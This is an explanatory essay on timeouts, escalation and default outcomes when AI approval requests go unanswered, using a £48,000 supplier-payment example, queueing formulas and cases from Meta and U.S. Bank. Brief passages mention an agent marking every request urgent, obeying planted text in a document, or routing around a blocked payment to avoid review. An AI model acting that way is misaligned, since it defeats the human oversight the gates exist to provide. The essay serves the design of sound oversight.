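# Review timeouts and escalation paths in human oversight of AI decisions: what should happen when no reviewer acts

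## How an automated decision comes to wait for a person

Human oversight of an automated system means that at least one person watches the system, judges its decisions and can step in. This is roughly the definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority that checks how EU institutions handle personal data. People can oversee a system before it goes into use, while it runs, or afterwards through audits. The briefing concentrates on oversight while the system runs, because a person can then still stop an output before it takes effect.

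An automated decision is usually stopped at an approval gate, a point where the system must wait until a person approves or rejects a proposed action or decision. A trigger sends the case to the gate. The trigger may be a rule (any payment above a set amount) or a signal (the system's own confidence is low). The system then creates a request, a record of that one proposed action or decision for a reviewer to decide on.

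This works well enough while somebody answers, and accounts of good oversight tend to assume that somebody will. The EDPS briefing takes four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues: the reviewer needs a way to override the system, the information to judge its decision, the authority to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. All four assume that the reviewer is present. The briefing warns elsewhere that operators may not be ready or able to respond promptly. Giving reviewers better information does not solve the problem of an absent reviewer.

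### Two kinds of case

One kind of request comes from an AI agent, a program in which a language model works through a task by using tools to do things such as read files, run commands, send messages, and move money. The model only writes text. The program around it, which *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) calls the harness, carries out the actions and decides which need permission. According to the developer documentation of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the agent pauses when it requests a tool that no earlier rule has cleared. A person sees the tool's name and exact input, and can approve the action, approve it with changes, or refuse and explain why.

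*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design for business software in which an agent's action can wait for approval. The system saves a snapshot of the proposed action with all its details and a risk assessment, sends the request to the approvers named in the tool's policy, and suspends that chain of work. If the approver agrees, the system resumes from the snapshot, so the action that runs is the one the approver saw. If the approver refuses, the agent receives the reason. Meanwhile, the agent can continue with tasks that don't depend on that action.

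Designers mostly decide which actions must wait for a person by asking how much harm an action could do and whether anyone could reverse it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts actions into three tiers. Searches and calculations need no approval. Changing a file or sending an email also goes ahead, but the system notifies the user, who can undo it. Deleting data, publishing content or sending money must wait for explicit approval. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, written for Amazon's cloud customers, has the same three tiers, while Microsoft's *Approval Workflows* sorts actions into allow, deny and escalate. The boundaries are a matter of judgement. An email is hard to undo once sent, for example, but sending money clearly calls for approval.

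The other kind of request concerns an automated decision about a person, such as when software assesses a welfare claim, scores a loan application or marks a post for removal. Here the gate sits between the system's output and its effect on that person. The EDPS argues, for example, that a benefits system should alert a human operator, and hand over control where necessary, when income records conflict with what a claimant declared or when there are signs of hardship that no document proves. It also cautions that software can register high uncertainty and still carry on if nobody has built a mechanism for handing over. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) asks for "more formalised, robust, and fail-safe oversight processes" where a decision puts people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter ones elsewhere.

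The two cases work in much the same way, but different people do the waiting. When an agent stops to ask, the person waiting is often the one who gave it the task, and knows that a decision is pending. A benefit claimant may not even know that software was involved. Blocking can also have effects of its own while the review is pending. A post that a platform hides is in effect removed until the review ends, whereas money that an agent has not yet paid simply stays in the account.

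### Consent and objection

A person can control an automated action either through oversight by consent, where the action happens only after they say yes, or through oversight by objection, where it happens unless they say no in time.

The distinction is much older than AI agents. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) puts the two at adjacent levels on a ten-level scale of automation. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves", and at level 6 it allows the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the human. The middle tier of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* belongs at this level, because the user can try to undo the action but cannot prevent it. The Council advised keeping tasks with more uncertainty and risk at the lower levels of automation.

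*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for what the aviation literature calls management by consent, and pilots most often gave control as their reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception, in which the automation can start actions on its own, when time was short, workload was high, or the task mattered less. These are stated preferences, so they don't show which arrangement is safer. They also come from people who are in the cockpit when the question arises. If a pilot doesn't object, it is at least plausible that the pilot noticed and was content, but we can't infer that about a reviewer who has gone home.

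Under both consent and objection, a reviewer who replies in time can let the action through with a yes or stop it with a no. The two differ only when the reviewer doesn't reply. An organisation can therefore turn consent into objection by accident. If it requires approval but sets the system to go ahead when a timer runs out, it has built oversight by objection, even if the step is still labelled as approval.

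Joshi tries to avoid the wait by classifying each run of the agent as watched or unwatched. A run is watched if a person is there to answer questions, and unwatched if a schedule or another program started it. In an unwatched run, Joshi's rule is to refuse immediately anything that would need a person's permission, and to tell the agent that nobody is there. Joshi labels the rule "believed" rather than "tested". The rule also doesn't settle the intermediate case in which the organisation has named a reviewer and there is every reason to expect an answer, but the reviewer is away.

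### A payment on a Friday evening

In an invented example of that case, a company's finance agent requests approval at 18:40 on a Friday to pay £48,000 to a supplier whose bank details changed that day. The named reviewer is on leave.

A change of bank details shortly before a large payment can mean that someone is posing as the supplier to divert the money, or simply that the supplier has changed banks. The agent cannot tell which, but a person could probably find out with one call to a telephone number already on file. If the agent pays a fraudster, the company may not get the money back, while holding a genuine payment leaves the supplier unpaid over the weekend or longer.

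The company requires consent for such payments, so the £48,000 stays where it is while the request passes through its states.

| State | What it means | The supplier payment |
|---|---|---|
| Created | The trigger has stopped the action and the system has written the request | At 18:40 the change of bank details stops the payment |
| Sent | The request has gone to a reviewer | It arrives in the inbox of someone on leave |
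| Acknowledged | A reviewer has signalled that they have taken it, but has not decided | Nobody has done so |
| Decided | A person has approved or rejected the action | Nobody has done so |
| Expired | The final deadline has passed without a decision and the system has closed the request | This happens only if everyone stays silent |

A request can skip states. If a reviewer opens the message and approves the request at once, it goes straight from sent to decided. Acknowledgement has its own row because, without it, a reviewer who is busy checking the bank details looks the same as one who is away.

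Office software has long tracked such states. OASIS's *Web Services* (2010), an industry standards body's specification for software that hands tasks to people, moves a task from Created to Ready, then to Reserved when somebody claims it, to InProgress when work starts, and to Completed. If a task has several possible owners, one of them must claim it before it becomes Reserved, but if it has only one, the software reserves it for that person automatically. A supplier payment request addressed to a single named reviewer would therefore show as Reserved on Friday evening although nobody had looked at it, so an acknowledgement is useful only if the reviewer has to do something to give it.

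### The two deadlines

An open request has two deadlines. If no one answers by the response deadline, the request passes to someone else but stays open. If it is still unanswered at the final deadline, the system closes it without a person's decision.

In the table, the response deadline applies while the request is in the sent state. If it passes, the request returns to that state with a new recipient, which can happen several times, once for each person who does not answer. The single final deadline comes after all of these and moves the request to the expired state. For example, if the response deadline for the supplier payment passes on Friday night, a second person receives the same request, the money has still not moved, and either answer is still possible. If a manager finds the message after the final deadline and wants to approve the payment, somebody has to start a new request.

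The two deadlines in the OASIS specification set when work on a task must start and when it must finish, both counted from the task's creation. Missing either can send a notice or hand the task to someone else, but it does not close the task. In the specification's example, an insurance claim for 10,000 or more that nobody has started within three days goes to a specific person, Alan. The specification separately lists an "expire" event, which changes the task's state, and an "escalated" event, which does not. IBM's *State transition diagrams for to-do tasks* also has separate settings for when a task is due and when it expires. Anyone who configures such a system with one number labelled "timeout" should find out which of the two it controls.

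A request that passes its response deadline can be reassigned or escalated. Reassignment moves it to a backup reviewer with the same authority, such as another member of the finance team. Escalation moves it to someone with more authority, such as a supervisor or an independent body. The vocabulary of agent software blurs this distinction. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), for instance, "escalate" covers the first referral from the agent to a human approver. The narrower meaning is more useful for an unanswered request because it distinguishes asking a supervisor to decide from asking a colleague to cover.

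The default outcome is what the system does if no person has decided by the final deadline. Under automatic rejection, the system closes the request without carrying out the proposed action. Under approval by silence, the action goes ahead because nobody objected in time. Some systems can instead enter a safe state that their designers prepared for this purpose. For example, a driverless vehicle can stop if its remote operator does not respond, but there is no obvious equivalent for a payment.

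An organisation can also set no final deadline and keep the request open, with the action blocked, until a person decides. According to Anthropic's documentation, the pause for approval can last indefinitely. Joshi describes a trade-off in which a timeout that ends in refusal prevents a stall but "answers for the person", while an unlimited wait leaves the answer to the person but may stall the work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has one bullet point on what to do when no one responds, which lists a repeated notification, a safe default or a graceful abort.

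Whatever the default, a request that closes because time ran out should be marked "expired" rather than "rejected", which means that a person looked and said no. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for payments by AI agents, issues separate events for the two. Joshi describes one way they can be confused. A program that shuts down with a request still open may answer "cancel", which the agent then treats as a refusal. In the supplier's case, "rejected" would suggest that someone in finance had examined the new bank details and distrusted them, when nobody had looked at them.

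At 18:40, the company has a blocked payment and an open request that the reviewer will not see. How long should the system wait before sending the request to someone else, and how long before it stops waiting for an answer? Should the request go next to a colleague with the same authority or a supervisor with more? If that person doesn't respond either, should the system reject the payment, hold it, or do something else? Which of the reviewer, the finance team and the supplier should be told afterwards?

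## What goes wrong when a request can wait forever

The simplest rule for the £48,000 payment is to wait until a reviewer acts, however long that takes, so that the company can't lose the money by paying too soon. A system with no final deadline follows this rule even if nobody chose it.

Software can now wait a long time for an answer while using very few computing resources. Ordinarily, a program has to keep running while it waits, which takes up memory, and it may lose its place if the machine restarts. A durable workflow saves its progress to storage and stops, and the platform restarts it from the same point when an answer arrives. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who build agents on the company's cloud platform, recommends durable workflows for tasks that may need a long approval, and gives "months or years" as the typical wait.

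The low cost also makes a forgotten request harder to notice. A program stuck for a month would probably crash or show up on somebody's bill, but a stored request does neither and looks much the same after 200 days as it did after two.

Cloudflare tells developers to set a timeout so that workflows don't wait indefinitely. In its expense-claim examples, a reminder comes after 4 hours, escalation to a manager after 24 hours and the timeout after 7 days. But these are samples for developers to complete. The escalation step only writes "Escalating to manager" to a log, so the manager won't be notified if a developer copies it unchanged.

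### The case for waiting

It is often better to take an irreversible action late than to take it wrongly. Suppose that one in twenty requests like the supplier payment is fraudulent, that the company never recovers the money, and that each day's delay costs £100. Paying without a check then loses £2,400 on average, as much as 24 days of delay. On these invented numbers, holding the payment over a weekend is clearly better.

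However, this compares waiting only with paying without review. It isn't a reason to avoid asking a second person on Friday night, which takes almost no effort and could settle the matter within the hour.

The agent doesn't have to sit idle either. In the design that *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes, the system replies at once with an identifier for the pending request and an estimated wait, so the agent can tell the user about the delay, plan something else or carry on with other tasks. The finance agent, for example, could spend the weekend matching other invoices. This non-blocking approval is meant to stop one risky action from freezing the agent's whole session, and it seems well suited to that.

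Pan and Hou also claim that no valid task in their protocol can stall permanently, because every unfinished state has at least one way out. This doesn't follow for suspended actions, because the ways out are approval and rejection, which both need a person, and they describe no other way out if nobody responds. Their experiment doesn't resolve this, since its 50 tasks took an average of 4.6 seconds each, which leaves little time to wait for people.

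Waiting is therefore reasonable when delay does little harm and the action is irreversible. Most of the trouble comes from what else happens while the request is pending and the money stays safely in the account.

### The facts change and other work stops

Suppose the finance reviewer comes back after two weeks and approves the request, which still shows the facts as they were at 18:40 on the Friday. Since then, the supplier may have phoned about the invoice and a colleague may have paid it by hand. Or the supplier may have warned its customers that someone had broken into its email.

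The saved snapshot in Pan and Hou's design solves only part of the problem. It prevents anyone from changing the amount or account number while the request waits, but the facts in it may go out of date. It can't show, for example, whether the invoice is still unpaid.

A long wait can also outlast other safeguards. Pan and Hou's system recognises a repeated action and returns the earlier result instead of acting twice, but by default it looks back only 24 hours. Suppose a colleague gives up on the first payment request, submits a second one on Monday and gets it approved. If the reviewer approves the original ten days later, the system won't recognise it as a repeat, and the company will pay the supplier twice. Software can recheck the facts before it acts on a late approval, but the longer the request waits, the more it has to recheck.

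Anything that depends on the decision has to wait too. Non-blocking approval lets the agent do other work, but it doesn't help a supplier who won't ship the next order until the last one is paid for, or the staff who need those parts. A waiting task may also hold a lock, which prevents other programs from changing the same record. If the finance agent had locked the supplier's record, staff might be unable to correct the bank details that caused the delay.

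*The Approval Queue Nobody Drains*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, describes an agent's task that had been "in progress" since the previous Tuesday. It was sitting in an approval queue that nobody was watching, with no error or alarm, and the team found out when a customer complained. The post gives no details that anyone could check, so it is an illustration rather than evidence, but the mechanism is plausible because software designed to wait would not report waiting as a fault.

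### A backlog can hide that review has stopped

Somebody eventually asks about a single stuck request, but when hundreds are stuck, people get used to the queue. The organisation still has an approval step, a list of reviewers and a steady supply of requests, so its oversight appears to be working unless someone looks closely.

The average time to decision can hide a request that waits forever, because it counts only the requests that somebody has decided. If reviewers answer nine requests out of ten within an hour and never open the tenth, the average will be no more than an hour, however long the tenth waits. The tianpan.co post recommends tracking both the number of waiting requests and the age of the oldest. The number alone can mislead, because forty waiting requests may be a batch that arrived ten minutes ago, while two may have waited eight hours because the reviewer is on holiday.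 Only the age of the oldest request would reveal the one that nobody opened.

The best-documented backlog of this kind comes from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta normally acts against a post once software or a moderator finds it breaks the rules. Under a programme called cross-check, it delayed action on some posts so more people could look at them first. The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds to review its moderation, examined the programme in a December 2022 opinion.

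Cross-check had two queues. One was for accounts on a list that included politicians, news organisations, celebrities and business partners. The other was for posts that a ranking algorithm selected, whoever wrote them.

| | List-based review | General review |
|---|---|---|
| While the post waits | It stays visible | It stays visible |
| Final deadline | None | Two to four days |
| If nobody reviews it | It stays visible | Meta applies the original penalty |
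| Reviewed posts found to be within the rules | 30% to 90%, depending on the period | About 70% to 80% |

In the list-based queue, removal needed a person's approval and could wait for it indefinitely. Meta aimed for the first team to review a post within 12 to 120 hours, depending on how serious the suspected violation was. A final decision took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for posts by users in the United States and about 17 for those in Afghanistan and Syria. One post spent 222 days in the queue.

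Here the delay did cause harm, because the action waiting for review was the removal of a post. Meta told the Board that most views happen when content is fresh, so a removal on day 12 comes after most people who will ever see the post have seen it. In the periods when reviewers cleared only 30% of these posts, the other 70% had broken the rules and stayed up throughout the review. In a case newspapers reported in 2021, the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent. The video was online for more than a day, which Meta blamed on a backlog, and people viewed it 56 million times, according to an internal Meta review.

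Meta said that it "never intended to operate with a consistent backlog of cases" and that the waiting posts were probably of low severity. The Board doubted that this was always true, and the Neymar case supports the Board. Meta clearly knew that the queue existed, so the backlog wasn't hidden in the literal sense. What was missing was any point at which the lack of reviewers forced a decision. Meta measured how often reviewers overturned the initial finding, but gave the Board nothing to show that it tracked whether the final decisions were accurate. (These waiting times cover March 2021 to February 2022. Meta renamed the list-based programme in April 2024.)

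The general queue did have a final deadline, but this didn't solve the problem either. If reviewers hadn't reached a post after two to four days, Meta removed it or applied whatever other penalty it had planned. Yet reviewers cleared most of the posts they did reach. The Board concluded that Meta was very likely penalising a significant number of posts that were within the rules. The algorithm ranked posts partly by how likely the first finding was to be wrong, so the share within the rules may have been lower among posts that timed out. Even so, it would have to be much lower for the Board's conclusion to be wrong.

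Both queues were short of reviewers. Adding a deadline shifted the harm from the people who saw harmful posts to the people who had written acceptable ones. The Oversight Board asked Meta to match its review capacity to the number of posts it selected for review, and to hide or remove the most serious ones while they waited.

### People weaken the gate

People waiting for a decision usually can't make the reviewer answer, but they may be able to change which requests need review. A finance team could exempt known suppliers from the check on new bank details, or raise the amount at which it applies. With an AI agent, the person waiting may also control the settings and can turn approval off. Letting the agent plan something else while it waits also needs care, because the easiest alternative to a blocked payment may be a route that doesn't trigger review.

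When requests exceed what their staff can review, managers can hire more reviewers, accept a growing backlog, or adjust the triggers until the staff can handle the requests. U.S. Bank, a large American bank, adjusted its triggers in this way for years. The details are in *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that enforces the rules against money laundering.

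The bank used software to look for suspicious transactions and send alerts to investigators, who decided whether to report them to the authorities. From at least 2009 until July 2014, it set the software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month. The bank capped the six of its 22 detection rules that produced the most alerts. Those rules produced no new alert for an account that had set one off in the past 90 days, however suspicious the later activity was. For much of this time the bank had 25 to 30 investigators. In 2012 it had 30, and more than $340 billion in assets.

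To find out what the caps caused the bank to miss, staff investigated a sample of cases just below the cut-off, which nobody would normally have looked at. In November 2011 they concluded that, over the previous year, an average of half the transactions in these tests had led to a report of suspicious activity. Some employees wanted to lower the threshold so that investigators would see more cases, but the bank instead stopped the tests in April 2012.

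Investigators also left some of the remaining alerts unreviewed. A review of wire transfers in June 2013 found alerts on more than 57,000 customers, some of them possibly duplicates, of whom the bank had reviewed fewer than 100, or less than 0.2%. The bank later re-examined a limited part of the period and filed 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of suspicious activity that its alert limits had kept from investigators.

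FinCEN fined the bank $185 million, and the agency's director said the bank had chosen to cap alerts "rather than to increase capacity". The total from four US authorities was $613 million, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' summary, *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). FinCEN also fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

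The case shows how attractive the trigger is to anyone who needs to reduce a queue. Changing it takes a few settings, and anything it no longer catches doesn't appear in a backlog. But the case doesn't show that endless waiting leads people to weaken triggers. These alerts asked investigators whether to report a transaction, not whether to let it go ahead, and FinCEN says the caps let the bank employ fewer people. A final deadline on each alert wouldn't have removed that motive.

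This also means that a short queue can't show whether reviewers are keeping up or the system has stopped sending them cases. Staff can find out by regularly investigating a sample of the cases that did not trigger a review, as U.S. Bank's staff did until 2012.

### If the request keeps changing hands

A defender of unlimited waiting could accept all this and still blame neglect rather than the length of the wait. On this view, a request may stay open indefinitely as long as it always has a named owner and passes to someone else when that owner doesn't respond. This would deal with the unwatched queue in the tianpan.co post, where the request had no owner.

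Cross-check offers a partial test of whether passing a request on prevents long waits. A post in the list-based queue could go through up to five reviews, from the initial finding to a regional team, then a specialist team, then the same specialists with legal and policy staff, and finally Meta's global leadership. Posts in the United States still waited an average of 12 days. The comparison is imperfect because Meta passed a post on after a reviewer had judged that it broke the rules, not because a reviewer had failed to act. But in both cases each new reviewer has other work, so the request may just join another queue.

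If a request moves to the next approver only when the current one doesn't respond, the company also runs out of approvers. With three approvers and four hours for each, everyone's time to act on the supplier payment has run out after 12 hours. The request can then stay with the third person without moving further, or go back to the first.

Contacting the same three people again makes sense if their absence is temporary. All three may be away on Friday night, and one of them will probably be back at work on Monday morning. It achieves nothing if the messages are going to an old address, if the team no longer exists, or if each person assumes that another will deal with the request. The software gets no reply in any of these cases, so it can't tell them apart. Each round also adds to the messages these people haven't answered, and they may well pay less attention to the next one.

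The defence is much stronger if the request has a review date, when a named person must look at the current facts and decide whether to keep waiting or close the request. The company could then hold the payment for weeks, as long as somebody renewed the hold at each review. But that person may not answer either, so the system still needs an instruction to follow if the date passes without a decision.

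## Setting deadlines by urgency and by what reviewers can handle

On Friday evening, the request for the £48,000 payment still needs a response deadline and a final deadline. Both should be late enough to allow a careful review but early enough to limit the harm from delay. Whether reviewers can meet such deadlines depends on how many reviewers there are and how much other work they have.

### How long a request can wait

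To find the upper limit, work backwards from the moment when delay starts to do real harm. Let L be the time from the creation of the request until that moment, and let E be the time it takes to carry out a decision once someone has made it. The final deadline can then come no later than L − E after the request's creation. If the system may ask n people in turn, they have to share that time, and the average turn can be no longer than

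(L − E) / n

E is easy to forget, but an approval that arrives just before the deadline is useless if the bank then needs two hours to act on it. OpenClaw's *Codex timeouts and turn settlement*, part of the documentation for a program that runs AI agents, describes a time budget that includes E. One type of call that needs a person's approval gets 15.5 minutes (930 seconds), with ten minutes for the person to respond and the rest for preparing and applying the change.

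Suppose the supplier in the example is genuine and will ship the next parts on Monday afternoon if the money arrives by noon. If the finance team allows two hours for the transfer, somebody must approve it by 10:00 on Monday, which is 63 hours and 20 minutes after 18:40 on Friday. The reviewer, a colleague and the finance manager can each approve it, so equal turns would give each of them about 21 hours.

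The arithmetic is right, but the schedule is bad because only the manager would have any office hours in which to act. The reviewer's turn would last until 15:47 on Saturday and the colleague's until 12:53 on Sunday. If the office opens at 8:00, there are just two working hours before the deadline, or 40 minutes each if the three people split them equally. A company that sets deadlines needs to count the hours in which people are likely to look, not every hour on the clock as the formula does.

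The turns can differ in length, as long as they add up to no more than L − E. Short early turns usually make sense. If the reviewer has an hour on Friday evening and misses it, the company has lost one of its 63 hours and sent one more message.

Often the harm from delay builds up gradually rather than starting at a single moment. In the earlier example, each day of delay costs £100, so the company has to decide how much it is willing to lose. If it will accept losing £300, L is three days.

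Harm can also begin before anyone reviews the case, as it did with the harmful posts in Meta's cross-check queue. L is then close to zero, and no deadline for reviewers can solve the problem. A driver may have only seconds to take over from an automated car, so the car needs a prepared response of its own.

### Sorting requests by urgency

Working out L for each request would take time that reviewers could spend on the request itself. Defining a few tiers and assigning each request to one by rule is more practical. The figures below are invented, but each turn follows from the formula.

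| Request | Time until harm (L) | Time to carry out (E) | People asked in turn (n) | Average turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a failing payment server | 30 minutes | 6 minutes | 2 | 12 minutes |
| Release an order before the lorry leaves | 5 hours | 1 hour | 2 | 2 hours |
| Pay the supplier by Monday noon | 65 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours | 3 | 21 hours |
| Close a dormant customer account | 30 days | 1 day | 3 | Nearly 10 days |

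A single deadline for all four would be far too late for the server or needlessly early for the account. Ripple's *Configurable Approval Timeouts* explains that the company, which sells software for holding and moving digital assets, used to give every approval request 60 minutes. Customers said that different operations needed different times, and they can now choose anything from 5 minutes to 24 hours for each group of approvers. Ripple suggests 5 to 30 minutes for work such as time-sensitive trading.

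The agent shouldn't choose the tier. A model trying to finish a task may mark every request as urgent, and a document it reads may contain planted text telling it to do so. In OpenClaw's design, the ten-minute approval window sits within a fixed budget that nothing the model writes can change. A rule based on recorded facts, such as the amount and the invoice's due date, is harder to manipulate, but somebody should still check where the facts came from. A fraudster posing as a supplier has reason to press for quick payment, so an email demanding the £48,000 tonight shouldn't shorten the review and may justify a longer one.

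### Deadlines in use

Published deadlines range from seconds to months. The shortest come from code that developers write to show how approval works. *What happens when nobody approves the agent* (2026), a developer's blog post, presents a sample agent that allows five seconds for an answer and asks up to five times. *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, from Temporal, which sells software for durable workflows, includes a sample request that times out after five minutes. The example in Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* allows a week.

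Outside software, review deadlines can run to months. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) gives the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s deadlines for reviewing new drug applications as six months for priority drugs and, since 1997, ten months for most others.

| Time allowed | What is waiting | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds, up to five times | An agent's request to use a tool | *What happens when nobody approves the agent* |
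| 5 minutes | An agent's transfer of $5,000 | Microsoft |
| 5 minutes | A risky action such as deleting data from a live database | Temporal |
| 10 minutes | A change that an agent asks OpenClaw to make | OpenClaw |
| 5 minutes to 24 hours (formerly 60 minutes) | An operation that a group must approve | Ripple |
| 7 days | A workflow that needs approval | Cloudflare |
| 6 or 10 months | An application to sell a new drug | Carpenter and colleagues |

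The five-minute defaults suit someone who has given an agent a task and is still at the keyboard, but not a reviewer who is away. Microsoft's tutorial mentions the possibility that the reviewer is on vacation, then sets a deadline of 300 seconds and describes that or more as typical for real systems. A 300-second deadline would close the supplier payment request at 18:45 on Friday, 63 hours before the company needs an answer, so a colleague who checked their phone after dinner could no longer approve it.

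Laws that require human oversight don't necessarily set a deadline for the human to act. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which does not yet apply, will require that people can monitor high-risk systems, override their outputs and stop them, but it sets no response time.

When the law sets a deadline, it is usually to protect someone waiting for a decision. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states have to put into national law, gives couriers, drivers and other platform workers the right to ask for a review of an automated decision, and gives the platform two weeks to reply in writing. Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide public health cover to mostly older Americans, normally have 72 hours to decide an expedited request and seven days for a standard one that needs prior authorisation. A request qualifies as expedited if the standard wait could seriously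 endanger the patient's life, health or recovery. These deadlines cover the whole decision, so an organisation that sends a request to several people in turn has to fit all their reviews within the legal limit.

### What the reviewers can keep up with

A deadline can leave plenty of time on paper and still fail because the reviewer has forty other requests. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives an estimate of how often this will happen. In its standard model for a team that shares one queue, the probability that a request waits longer than t is

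P(W > t) = C · exp(−(cμ − λ)t)

Here W is the time a request waits before someone starts to review it. On average, λ (lambda) requests arrive each hour, and each of the c reviewers on duty can complete μ (mu) reviews an hour. C is the probability that a new request has to queue because every reviewer is busy, and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

C depends on how much work there is for the team. Let a = λ/μ, which is the average number of reviewers that the work keeps busy. Then

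C = B / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + B), where B = (a^c / c!) · c/(c − a)

The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. With two reviewers, the sum before B has only the terms 1 and a.

A team that receives 10 requests an hour and spends an average of 10 minutes on each has a λ of 10 and a μ of 6. The work keeps a = 10/6, or about 1.67, reviewers busy. With two reviewers, B is 8.33 and C is 8.33/(1 + 1.67 + 8.33), or about 0.76. The team can complete 12 reviews an hour, two more than it receives, so the probability that a request waits more than half an hour is 0.76 × exp(−2 × 0.5), or about 28%.

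| | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews the team can complete in an hour | 12 | 18 |
| Spare capacity in an hour (cμ − λ) | 2 | 8 |
| Chance of having to queue (C) | 76% | 30% |
| Chance of waiting more than 30 minutes | 28% | 0.5% |
| Average wait | 23 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Wait that only 5% of requests exceed | 82 minutes | 13 minutes |

Adding a third reviewer increases the team's capacity by half but quadruples its spare capacity, which is what clears a queue. The formula doesn't apply with only one reviewer, because the backlog grows by four requests an hour whatever the deadline.

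The last row of the table is the most useful for setting a deadline. It comes from solving the formula for t, which gives t = ln(C/p)/(cμ − λ), where p is the share of requests the organisation accepts will wait too long and ln is the natural logarithm. A two-reviewer team that promises to start every review within half an hour will be late for more than a quarter of requests. If it promised 82 minutes, it would be late for one request in twenty, which at this rate is still one every two hours. These times cover only the wait for a review to start, so a deadline for the decision has to include the review itself.

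### What the formula leaves out

In the model, requests arrive at random around a steady average rate, most reviews are short and a few are long, and reviewers take the requests in order. The number of reviewers on duty is constant.

Agents can keep sending requests after reviewers go home. If 10 requests an hour arrive around the clock and each takes an average of 10 minutes to review, they add up to 240 requests and 40 hours of reviewing a day. Three reviewers working eight hours each supply only 24 hours. They start the morning with 160 requests from the previous 16 hours and end the day with 96 still waiting, before the next night's requests arrive. The table's figure of 0.5% would be badly wrong for this team, even though the number of reviewers and the average review time are the same.

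Requests can also arrive together. If a bank changed the format of its account numbers, for example, agents might ask about 60 suppliers at once. Three reviewers would need 3 hours and 20 minutes to work through them even if nothing else arrived. The assumption that requests arrive independently fails when they share a cause, which is likely when agents run from the same settings.

Mixed urgency is easier to deal with. Suppose two of the 10 requests each hour are urgent and go to the front of the queue, without interrupting a review already under way. With two reviewers, the average wait for an urgent request drops from 23 minutes to about 5, and the others wait about 27 minutes. That is a good trade, but it depends on most requests being routine. If eight of the 10 count as urgent, they wait 11 minutes on average and the remaining two wait 68. A company may well end up with that many urgent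 requests if it lets every department label its own.

The formula also assumes that each request stays in the queue until someone reviews it. In practice, a request that misses its response deadline moves to another reviewer. This makes the first queue shorter than the formula predicts, but doesn't reduce the number of requests that need review.

Reviewers can also shorten the wait by spending less time on each request. If the same two people take 6 minutes over each request instead of 10, the chance of a request waiting more than half an hour falls from 28% to about 0.2%. This is a bigger improvement than hiring a third reviewer, and it costs nothing, so a manager who measures only response times will find it very attractive.

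### How little time is too little

The lower limit is the time a reviewer needs to notice the request, understand it, find any missing information and decide. For the supplier payment, almost all of this time is spent waiting for one telephone call. If the supplier's accounts office is closed until 9:00 on Monday and the company has no other way to check, nobody can responsibly approve the payment before then, though a reviewer can refuse it at any time. The upper limit was 10:00 on Monday, which leaves one hour for a sound approval. Adding more people on Saturday would not lengthen that hour.

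The lower limit also restricts how many people the system can ask one after another. The failing server left 24 minutes for review, so if a sound decision takes 10 minutes, there is time to ask only two people. The company can ask everyone at the same time instead, but this interrupts them all.

An organisation can estimate the review time by timing its own reviewers, but the time they spend now may not be the time a careful review needs. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns cases in which a court may rule against someone who has not responded to a claim. Court staff typically spend about four minutes on each case, which may reflect their skill or a heavy workload. For an experiment with less experienced people, the researchers set a 10-minute limit based on average times from a pilot. A deadline near the average would cut short the review of many harder cases,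 which most need a person's judgment. It would be better to use the time within which, say, 95% of careful pilot reviews finish.

When reviewers have too little time, they may rely more on the software they are supposed to check. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested this in computational pathology, where software helps to assess tissue samples. It measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their own first answer towards the AI's, and found that this increased under time pressure. Time pressure did not significantly change how often participants showed automation bias, which means following the AI when it is wrong, but it appeared to make the resulting errors worse.

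Participants in the study generally did better with the AI than without it, and the drop in performance under time pressure was less evident when they had its help. The researchers note that the way they simulated time pressure may have affected this. A good recommendation can apparently make up for some lost time, but a bad one seems to do more damage when time is short, and approval gates exist to catch bad recommendations.

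Other research points the same way. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven earlier studies as evidence that time pressure makes people depend more on outside tools. Its own experiment gave 20 people one hour and another 20 four hours to build web applications with any AI tools they liked. The aim was to validate a new measure of reliance, which should give higher scores to the people with less time. This test assumes that time pressure increases reliance, so it can't provide strong independent evidence for that effect.

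The order in which a reviewer sees information may also matter. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compares showing people AI advice before and after they give their own answer. Showing it afterwards slows people down, and earlier research found that it reduces overreliance. For the supplier payment, the reviewer would see the old and new bank details and make a provisional decision before seeing the agent's reasons for paying. A company that wants this more careful review has to set a longer deadline.

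### Decisions made just before a deadline

These experiments are short and artificial. The best-known evidence on deadlines in real decisions comes from the FDA, and researchers still disagree about it.

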